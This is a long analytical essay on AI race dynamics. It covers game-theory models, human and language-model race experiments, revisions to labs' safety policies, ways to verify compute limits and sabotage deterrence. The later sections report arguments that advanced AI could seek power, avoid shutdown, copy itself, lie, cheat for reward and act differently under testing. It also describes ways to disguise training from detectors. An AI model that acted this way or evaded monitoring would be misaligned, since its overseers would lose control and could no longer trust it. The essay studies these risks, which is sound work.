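A company that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 75%, going first reduces its expected damage by 5% of D. When D is 100, this lowers the value at which it would deploy from 12.5 to 6.25. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes the company want to deploy sooner, not later. The paper calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and interprets statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as showing the same reasoning. Two rivals can both have this incentive if each believes it is the safer one, although at least one of them must be wrong.

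Besides prize sharing, the paper proposes requiring the developer to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys AI without independent safety certification. In the example, a deposit of 200, or twice D, would stop deployment until the two sides' combined expected benefit exceeded their combined expected cost. Giving the loser 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but the paper finds that smaller deposits also help and that they suit accidents from which society could recover.

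RAND's example shows why it matters who bears a loss. A penalty of 17 that fell only on a country that accelerated would make caution the better choice whatever its rival did, but a shared loss of 1,000 would leave both countries racing if each expected the other to race.

### People and language models in race games

These models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a technology race. Participants were paired, and each acted for a company in the race. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed it.

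In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. An Unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, they shared the points.

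Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, which would make a winning or tied player lose everything they had earned in the race. For a player who had always chosen Unsafe, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was proportionally lower for players who had chosen Unsafe less often. The table shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on, and what each member of a pair could expect to earn if both always made the same choice.

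| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points if both always play Safe | Points if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Participants who chose riskier gambles before the race were also no more likely to play Unsafe.

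People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%. However, the researchers added the 10% group later, and about two-thirds of its members were from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. At 10%, players also had little reason to be careful, since two players who always raced could expect to earn slightly more than two who never did.

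The high rate of Unsafe play at 90% risk is less reckless than it looks. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, and against an opponent who always played Safe, it turned a tie worth 50 points into a win worth 100. At every level of risk, players therefore had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. But they chose it far more often, and so gave up much of what two careful players would have earned.

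The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it does not prove that one move caused the next, but the pattern resembles the reciprocity that people show in other repeated games.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices. Across all situations, players who were ahead were no less likely to choose Unsafe than players who were behind.

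*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, a much larger change than people showed.

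These figures are weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a real race. When the researchers told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, the rate of Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious. Correct play also requires arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model tested outside the group of seven, recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22% of the time. A model that makes such mistakes may choose Unsafe without weighing the risk.

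Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady increase one would expect from Armstrong's model, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these races are not a clean test of that model.

Every player in both experiments had a rival, so the results cannot show that competition makes people take more risks. Showing that would require a comparison group developing the same technology alone. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the games do not test how people respond to a catastrophe that everyone shares. Unlike the players, who competed for £2, the head of an AI laboratory answers to customers, regulators and a safety team, and has far more to gain by winning.

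### What companies have promised, and changed

Anthropic is the clearest real example of a company giving up a safety commitment under competitive pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

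Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for narrowing its safety pledge. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic argued that this could make the world less safe.

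This reasoning is correct in RAND's game, because a competitor that becomes careful while its rival races gives up 16 and prevents nothing. It is also an example of the saviour premium, because it assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the laboratories that would overtake it. That may be true, but any laboratory that believed the same of itself could use the argument to justify continuing.

The argument also assumes that a pause would have no effect on rivals. In the experiment with people, players were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so. A game played for £2 is weak evidence about AI companies, but it gives some reason to think that one competitor's caution can make others more cautious.

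The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless. If other laboratories also stop trusting these promises, each will expect less restraint from its rivals and have more reason to race.

Even before 2026, Anthropic's policy made an exception for competition. From October 2024, it allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The company would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 rewrite replaced the original policy's promise to pause with a promise to match competitors' safety efforts. It covers rivals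 in a separate appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July.

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

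Such exceptions are reasonable for a company that expects its own restraint to prevent very little. They also let one developer's carelessness spread. If the least careful laboratory drops a safeguard, a second can cite it as a reason to do the same, and a third can cite both. The conditions in OpenAI's framework might slow this, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

Companies sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened its security and began rewriting its safety framework. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts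 that accidents short of a global disaster will not deter competitors, because the prize for winning remains just as large. OpenAI's pause counts against the strongest version of that prediction, although it applied to one training run and OpenAI presented it as temporary.

The pause is easier to understand as a response to harm that would fall on OpenAI itself. A company whose AI breaks into someone else's computers can face lawsuits, lose customers and attract new regulation, and its rivals do not share those costs. Such costs are like the penalty of 17 in RAND's example. A catastrophe that hurt everyone would be like the shared cost in that example, which gives a company much less reason to be careful on its own.

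Some safety work also pays for itself. Businesses are unlikely to let an AI agent handle their accounts if it leaks data or ignores instructions, so a laboratory can sell more agents by making them more dependable. Competition encourages this kind of safety work. It gives laboratories much less reason to address dangers that customers cannot see before they buy, such as the possibility that a model would help someone make a weapon or behave differently once it had more power.

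The law can require companies to do more safety work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's safety and security practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. A company can do the work a law requires without falling behind if the law also applies to its main rivals and the authorities enforce it. California and the European Union can set conditions for companies that do business there, but they have little power over a Chinese laboratory that does not.

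Voluntary standards could have a similar effect if enough companies joined. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to develop such standards with other leading laboratories, with or without government support, and called for international rules on when development should slow or stop. These proposals and the autumn's calls to pace AI development fit RAND's coordination game.

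## Why a promise to slow down is hard to trust

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could arrange "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange to model why rivals who want the same thing may fail to get it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly describe the competition between states over superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

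### How much suspicion restarts a race

In RAND's two-country game, both countries do best under joint caution once the shared harm from racing, c, exceeds 16. But neither country knows what the other is doing. Let q be the probability that a country gives to its rival racing. Racing raises the country's expected prize by 16 whatever the rival does. It also brings about the harm c, but only if the rival would have been cautious, because otherwise the harm comes anyway. The expected extra harm is therefore c(1 − q), and racing pays when

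16 > c(1 − q)

which is the same as

q > 1 − 16/c

| Shared harm, c | A country races if it puts the chance that its rival is racing above |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20% |
| 25 | 36% |
| 50 | 68% |
| 100 | 84% |

At c = 25, a country that is 60% sure of its rival's good faith should still race, but at c = 50, it should hold back even if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be cheating. The rival is making the same calculation, so a country must also consider how much the rival trusts it. Two governments could both want restraint, and both know this, yet still race because each thinks the other is nervous enough to race.

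Inspections can help without removing all doubt. Suppose a country initially sees a 50% chance that its rival has a secret programme, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. At c = 25, a clean report lowers its suspicion below 36% if the inspectors would have caught at least 44% of secret programmes. If the country starts out 80% suspicious, they would have to catch 86%. Inspections that are good enough for wary partners may therefore not be enough for enemies.

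When c is below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. Inspection can still help if it leads to retaliation. Abraham and colleagues also model a race in rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Suppose that both countries promise caution, but race permanently once either catches the other cheating. Suppose too that c is 10 and that racing brings no extra income before AGI. A country that cheats then gains 16 multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in that round, but loses 10 because the race that follows makes the harm certain. Restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below 62.5%.

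A round in this model is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. Slow inspection makes rounds longer, so AGI is more likely to arrive before the other side can retaliate. An inspection delay that was harmless when AGI seemed decades away could wreck an agreement once AGI seems a year away.

### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing at full speed). The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a steady speed g, more slowly than a racing firm's capability.

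Disaster risk depends on how far the frontier is ahead of the safety threshold. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk either stays the same or grows as the frontier moves further ahead. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the firms' existing AI remains past the threshold until safety catches up. In this model, pacing ultimately means keeping the frontier level with the threshold.

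A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β. The outcome depends on how these rates compare with the effective risk, which is the constant level of risk that would make racing from the threshold as costly as it really is. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, from one of the paper's examples.

| Effective risk | What can be stable | In the example |
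|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower limit on the risk is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing instead of slowing down together. If the risk is smaller than that, both prefer to race and have no slowdown to negotiate. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone, since its capability then grows more slowly while its rival's does not. Above that limit, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

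Between the limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At an effective risk of 0.9, two level firms can each expect 0.400 for every unit of current profit if both pace for ever, and 0.345 if both race. If a firm with a small lead slows down, lets its rival catch up and then finds that the rival will not stop, it gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Racing is still stable, although the loss from misplaced trust and the gain from racing are both small here.

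A high enough risk can rule out racing in this game but not in RAND's, because a careful leader in this game prevents the disaster for as long as it stays ahead.

Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that a stable race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm. If safety has fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm exposed to danger in the meantime. Two firms that put off an agreement until the danger is obvious may therefore find that neither still prefers pacing.

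The model leaves out much that would affect a real agreement. In it, firms cannot speed up safety research by spending more on it, and they ignore the harm a disaster would do to others. If they counted that harm, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### Why private progress makes pacing harder

Laboratories keep their newest models private for a time. To study the effect of this delay, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a model and releasing it. A rival learns of the model only when it is released, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create risk. A firm that secretly speeds up from g to the top speed of 1 gains an extra (1 − g)L of capability before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

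At intermediate risk, pacing is stable only if the lag is short enough. If risk is constant once the frontier passes safety, the formula gives the following limits on the lag for the example above, in the model's units of time.

| Risk | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

These units do not translate into months, but the pattern is that firms seeing only moderate danger can tolerate hardly any secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the laboratory.

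Their July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models firms that cannot restart once they stop and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival followed. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

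More transparency does not always help in this model. When each firm learns sooner whether the other has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in transparency can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, while a larger improvement restores it. This supports stopping on an agreed date, so that nobody has to go first. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic has described a pause as a synchronised halt by leading laboratories in several countries, subject to effective verification.

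### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing power is being used as its owner says, and that nobody has a large undeclared supply. If they fail at either task, a violation can go undetected.

Chips are a natural place to start because they are physical objects that few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes licences that record the buyer of each advanced chip and every later transfer, with inspectors and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips stay where they should. Officials could introduce them quickly, since export-control agencies already do similar work. Chips could also time signals from known landmarks to estimate their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which would be enough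 to show which country they were in.

A register of new sales would miss chips already in circulation, including those smuggled into China. China would also have to declare the chips Huawei makes. Even a complete register would show how much AI a country could train but not what it was training.

Governments can already use satellites to look for undeclared data centres without the other side's permission. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes these centres as easy to spot, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that infrared images can reveal their heat. Satellite imagery works best for very large sites and reveals little about the equipment inside. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, for example, has a very wide range.

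A government determined to cheat would probably avoid building another site like Horinger. It could scatter chips among ordinary data centres and connect them over a network, though the work would run more slowly. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the think tank IFP calls on US intelligence agencies to combine satellite images with intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip supply chain, much as they track nuclear material. The government that collects this evidence may find it convincing, but other countries can seldom check it.

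### Recognising a training run

An agreement would ideally ban only dangerous AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls that aim intractable at present, because people understand the dangers too poorly, and proposes the more limited goal of checking that nobody is using chips for large training runs. Such runs leave physical traces. Thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so a site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips that answer customers' requests handle a constantly changing mix of work, so their power use has no steady rhythm.

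Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a simple meter on a data centre's power supply could detect the rhythm of AI training. In five-minute samples of simulated data, their method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of samples without one. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, and inspectors could attach it to an existing building without relying on the operator's equipment.

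Only one of the eight ways of hiding training that were tested defeated the method, which was to vary the work in each cycle by extreme amounts. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, a model trained this way also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same quality.

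That extra cost makes cheating less attractive even when it succeeds. If it raised a cautious country's chance of beating a cheating rival in RAND's example from 30% to 40%, the gain from racing would fall from 16 to 8. At c = 25, the country could then tolerate a 68% chance that its rival was cheating, up from 36%.

All of this comes from simulations, because Kimpson and colleagues had no power readings from a real facility with many chips. The meter also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other programs with a similar cycle can set it off. Closer measurements are more accurate but need more of the operator's cooperation. Kimpson and colleagues cite Gargiulo and Kulp, who separated training from other work with 97% accuracy by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. They also cite Rahman and Tajdari, who reached 98.2% with readings from the chips' own sensors. Accuracy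 fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

### Checking what happens inside a laboratory

It is much harder to check what a laboratory does with models it has already trained. An AI agent looking for better training methods uses chips much as an agent writing software for a customer does, so inspectors would probably learn little about such research from a meter designed to detect training. Yet automated research is what many people most want to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in a letter to prepare for pacing it. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

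Inspectors could ask the laboratory to declare its work and then check the declaration. One way to check is to record the data that passes between chips and repeat a sample of the work on separate computers to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to capture this data, but so far it is only a schematic design. Chips could also log their own activity, which would give the most detailed record. But the inspecting country would have to trust the chip's maker, and neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a log from a chip made by the other's leading company.

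People are the other source of information. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, and interviews with staff nearly as simple. How well both methods work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A secret project with 500 researchers has 500 possible informants, but that number will fall as AI takes over more of the research.

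IFP finds that none of the technical methods is mature. By a measure it calls optimistic, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and most of the promising ideas have yet to become working prototypes. It recommends a competition in which teams sign mock agreements about how to use real computer clusters, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team has cheated. That would be a much better test than the cooperative conditions behind one frequently reported success. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to deceive it.

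IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce an agreement within one country today. An international agreement signed before the technology is ready would need blunter measures, such as large-scale inspections or data centre closures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check. It would also allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, so the chips could run existing AI but would struggle to train new models. Under the first rule, customers would lose useful services and companies would lose income, which makes governments less likely to sign.

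### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector who can read a laboratory's code to check compliance can also copy that code. A list of data centres that helps inspectors would also help a military planner. Even honest reports of progress can make a close race more dangerous, as in Armstrong's model.

Verification researchers therefore look for ways to check one fact without revealing anything else. A power meter does this fairly well, because it shows when a site is busy but not what its models have learned. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether the project complied. In IFP's version, the AI would then erase its memory. Each side would still have to trust the inspector, because the other could have given it hidden instructions.

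Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis on small computer clusters that both sides could physically guard. They would inspect only very large computing projects, those that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Some monitoring devices could also switch chips off, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This would prevent one government from using an inspection system to cripple a rival's economy.

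### Progress that needs no extra chips

These checks mostly involve counting chips or observing what they do, but better algorithms can produce the same AI with fewer chips. If software progress doubles what each chip can do every six months, as Sytsma assumes, a training run that needs 16,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years and about 60 in four. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would therefore allow steadily stronger AI. To stay equally effective, the limit would have to keep falling until it applied to clusters too small and numerous to inspect.

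An agreement would probably slow progress on algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but would not stop it. A laboratory could obey a limit on training, use its permitted chips to look for better algorithms and keep the results secret. If the agreement later broke down, the laboratory would start the new race with a lead that monitoring had not detected, much like the hidden lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

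Baker and colleagues raise a related problem with all such rules. Even if inspectors can prove that a model stayed under the computing limit, someone still has to show that models under that limit are safe, and show it again as algorithms improve.

### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

Governments that cannot trust each other's promises to slow down might instead deter each other by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that built it but lost control could destroy them. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage any such project, and a state that knows this has less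 reason to start one.

Sabotage could begin with spying and progress to hidden damage, such as corrupted training data or chips that fail unusually often. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling systems, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe states are already vulnerable to such sabotage, because data centres are easy to damage and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.

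In RAND's game, a credible threat to attack a rival's AI project acts as a penalty on racing alone, so it could produce restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma and without a treaty. But the threatening state has to find the project, decide that it is dangerous and be willing to attack, and each step raises difficulties.

Finding a secret AI project takes much of the same information as verifying a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that spies do not need permission, and that they could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack. That may be true of today's companies, but it is less likely to be true of a secret government project. A final burst of automated research might also take place inside an existing data centre, so satellites would have no new building to photograph.

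Errors do more harm when a government responds with sabotage than when it sends inspectors. At Kimpson and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.1%, separate daily tests at the 93 large AI sites in the IEA's outlook would produce about 34 false alarms a year even if every site complied. Inspectors could settle those with a visit, but sabotage could damage an innocent site and start the conflict it was meant to prevent. The victim of hidden sabotage can also misjudge what happened. Training runs often go wrong without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide, but a government that mistakes an attack for a fault learns no lesson from it. It may also mistake a real fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

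It is also unclear how much AI progress should trigger an attack. A nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event, whereas AI improves in many steps, each perhaps too small to justify an attack. Governments might recognise the decisive step only afterwards. If they fear that, they may attack early, and a rival that does not know their limit cannot be sure of staying within it. *Superintelligence Strategy* urges states to make their intentions clear in advance, and it treats AI research that runs entirely without people as especially dangerous. Fully automated research is a sensible limit, but laboratories are automating gradually, and nobody has agreed how much automation is too much. IFP wants officials to work out thresholds with the companies, but these would trigger a shift of resources into safety and wider use of AI, not an attack.

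Escalation is the most serious problem, since the states most likely to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states limit the danger by preferring cyberattacks to missiles and building data centres far from cities. They also suggest an understanding, modelled on the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other, that nobody will fortify data centres. These measures would reduce deaths in an attack, but they do less to prevent retaliation by a government that regards the loss of its most important AI project as an act of war.

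There is some historical evidence for both sides of this argument. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. States evidently consider attacking first when a rival is about to gain a powerful weapon. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons. A Chinese or American leader who remembered this might doubt that the other side would strike.

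Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a bleaker result from a single-round game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The threat of sabotage does not prevent conflict in that game, because each side's best choice is to carry it out. Whether real rivals would behave this way depends on how much the attacker would lose by attacking, so fear of retaliation could either prevent sabotage or make the threat of it not credible.

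Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect such a standoff to last for decades. They think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections and a reason to accept them, since no state would want a rival to mistake its ordinary data centres for an attempt to build superintelligence. They also propose off-switches under joint control. Such an agreement would need the same chip counts, meters and inspectors as a promise to slow down.

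## How belief in control or loss of control changes the incentive

Treaties, inspections and threats of sabotage are all meant to change what a government or company can gain by racing. A change of belief about AI could have the same effect without any agreement. People who expect to control superintelligence think they would gain enormously by winning the race, but they would see nothing to gain if they came to believe it would escape their control.

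On the controllable-power view, whoever builds the most advanced AI will control the power it brings. Aschenbrenner's argument for winning the race depends on this, although he admits that control could fail. On the runaway-power view, sufficiently advanced AI will escape its builder's control, so nobody wins. Many people give some probability to both outcomes. Others regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, and expect it to spread gradually and leave people in charge.

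These beliefs can lead officials with the same aim to opposite policies. An American official who wants to protect the country from China should try to build superintelligence first if he thinks it can be controlled, and should try to stop anyone from building it if he thinks it can't. If AI is a normal technology, it matters more to get hospitals, factories and the armed forces to use it well.

### Aguirre's argument that superintelligence would absorb power

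Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. His paper *Control Inversion* (2025) sets out the runaway-power view in detail. For people to have meaningful control of an AI system, Aguirre argues, they must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system is doing
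- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

He argues that people could not do these things with superintelligence, partly because they would be competing for control with something faster and better at strategy than they are. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an AI cannot reach its goal once someone switches it off. A capable system therefore has reason to gain power and avoid shutdown, whatever it was built to do. On a website for general readers, Aguirre adds that it might copy itself or lie, and that people may one day find AI no easier to turn off than the internet.

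Speed would make a superintelligence hard to control even if it were inclined to obey. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as the executive does. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. In Clark (2025), *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, the staff of such a company find well-meaning ways to work around their boss because they cannot wait weeks for every answer. People in charge of a superintelligence would similarly have to choose between approving each decision, which would lose most of the speed that made the AI valuable, and delegating, which might leave them with only formal authority.

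Aguirre also argues that companies under pressure from the race will hand over more decisions to AI and spend less time on safeguards. He expects AI to advance from AGI to superintelligence faster than most people assume, which would leave developers little time to correct their mistakes.

He concludes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will grant its owners less power and absorb more. The winners of the race would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". The Future of Life Institute's *FLI newsletter November 2025* (2025) presents this as correcting the belief that the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain unprecedented power and wealth.

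Clark finds the comparison with the slow executive "quite persuasive", even though he works at one of the leading laboratories. He also thinks Aguirre's arguments are becoming harder to rebut, because problems researchers once predicted, such as AI that cheats to earn its reward in training, now appear in systems people use. This misbehaviour shows that training is unreliable, but it does not show that people could never regain control of a stronger system.

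Aguirre allows that people might control a superintelligence if developers increased its abilities slowly and proved mathematically that its software met their requirements, although this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice. In the executive summary of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes a different goal, "Tool AI", which could be very capable but would not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

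Tool AI would change the incentive if it supplied most of what companies want from AGI. Aguirre says companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating labour. A tool that helped a scientist find a drug would earn some of that money, but less than an agent that replaced the scientist, so companies would still be tempted to make their tools more autonomous. They already sell agents that work for hours with little supervision.

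### How much control would be enough?

Partial control can be useful. Shareholders do not understand most of what a large company does, and its board may meet only a few times a year, but they can still replace the managers. They rely on auditors, courts and rival managers who are about as clever as the people they check. Aguirre's executive would have such help only if some of the fast-moving staff remained loyal.

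Partial control matters for the race because a winner might not need control for long. Aguirre says that the first owner of superintelligence would not control it "for long if at all". A government that expected six months of obedience might think that was long enough to disable a rival's weapons, and might hope to shut the system down afterwards. The runaway-power view would deter such a government only if the government believed that control would fail before it could use the AI, or that it could not stop in time.

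Philosophers have questioned steps in the argument that capable AI would leave people powerless. The claim that AI will seek power rests heavily on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, and Thorstad challenges this basis for the claim in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly grants that AI will gain power and asks whether people would then lose theirs. Power in this debate includes money and useful technology, and an AI could gain both by creating new wealth without making anyone else poorer. Military power is different, because people could not be secure against an AI that could defeat their armies.

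*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives an economic argument that an AI might hesitate to build its own successor. In its example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips considers switching on another AI that is better at accumulating power. The new AI would put all its resources into gaining more power and return none to the first, which would then make fewer paperclips. The first AI therefore has the same control problem as its human owner and leaves its successor switched off. This could interrupt an intelligence explosion, but only if the AI foresaw the danger, could not solve the control problem and had a choice about whether to build the successor. At present, people at the laboratories decide whether to train a stronger model, and they are using AI to help train it.

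Control methods may also improve as AI does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this argument before rejecting racing. Alignment research, which tries to make AI act as its developers or users intend, may need to study powerful models, because methods that work on weak models can fail on stronger ones. AI can also do some of the research. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, but it disbanded the team responsible the next year. Google DeepMind expects AI to help people oversee other AI and perhaps to take over some of that work.

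AI overseers could address the argument about speed, since they would work as fast as the systems they watched, but somebody would have to know that they were reliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading systems can often detect when people are testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. An overseer trained in a similar way to the system it watches might also share its faults. AI oversight therefore gives some reason to hope for control, but a developer could easily overestimate how much control it provides.

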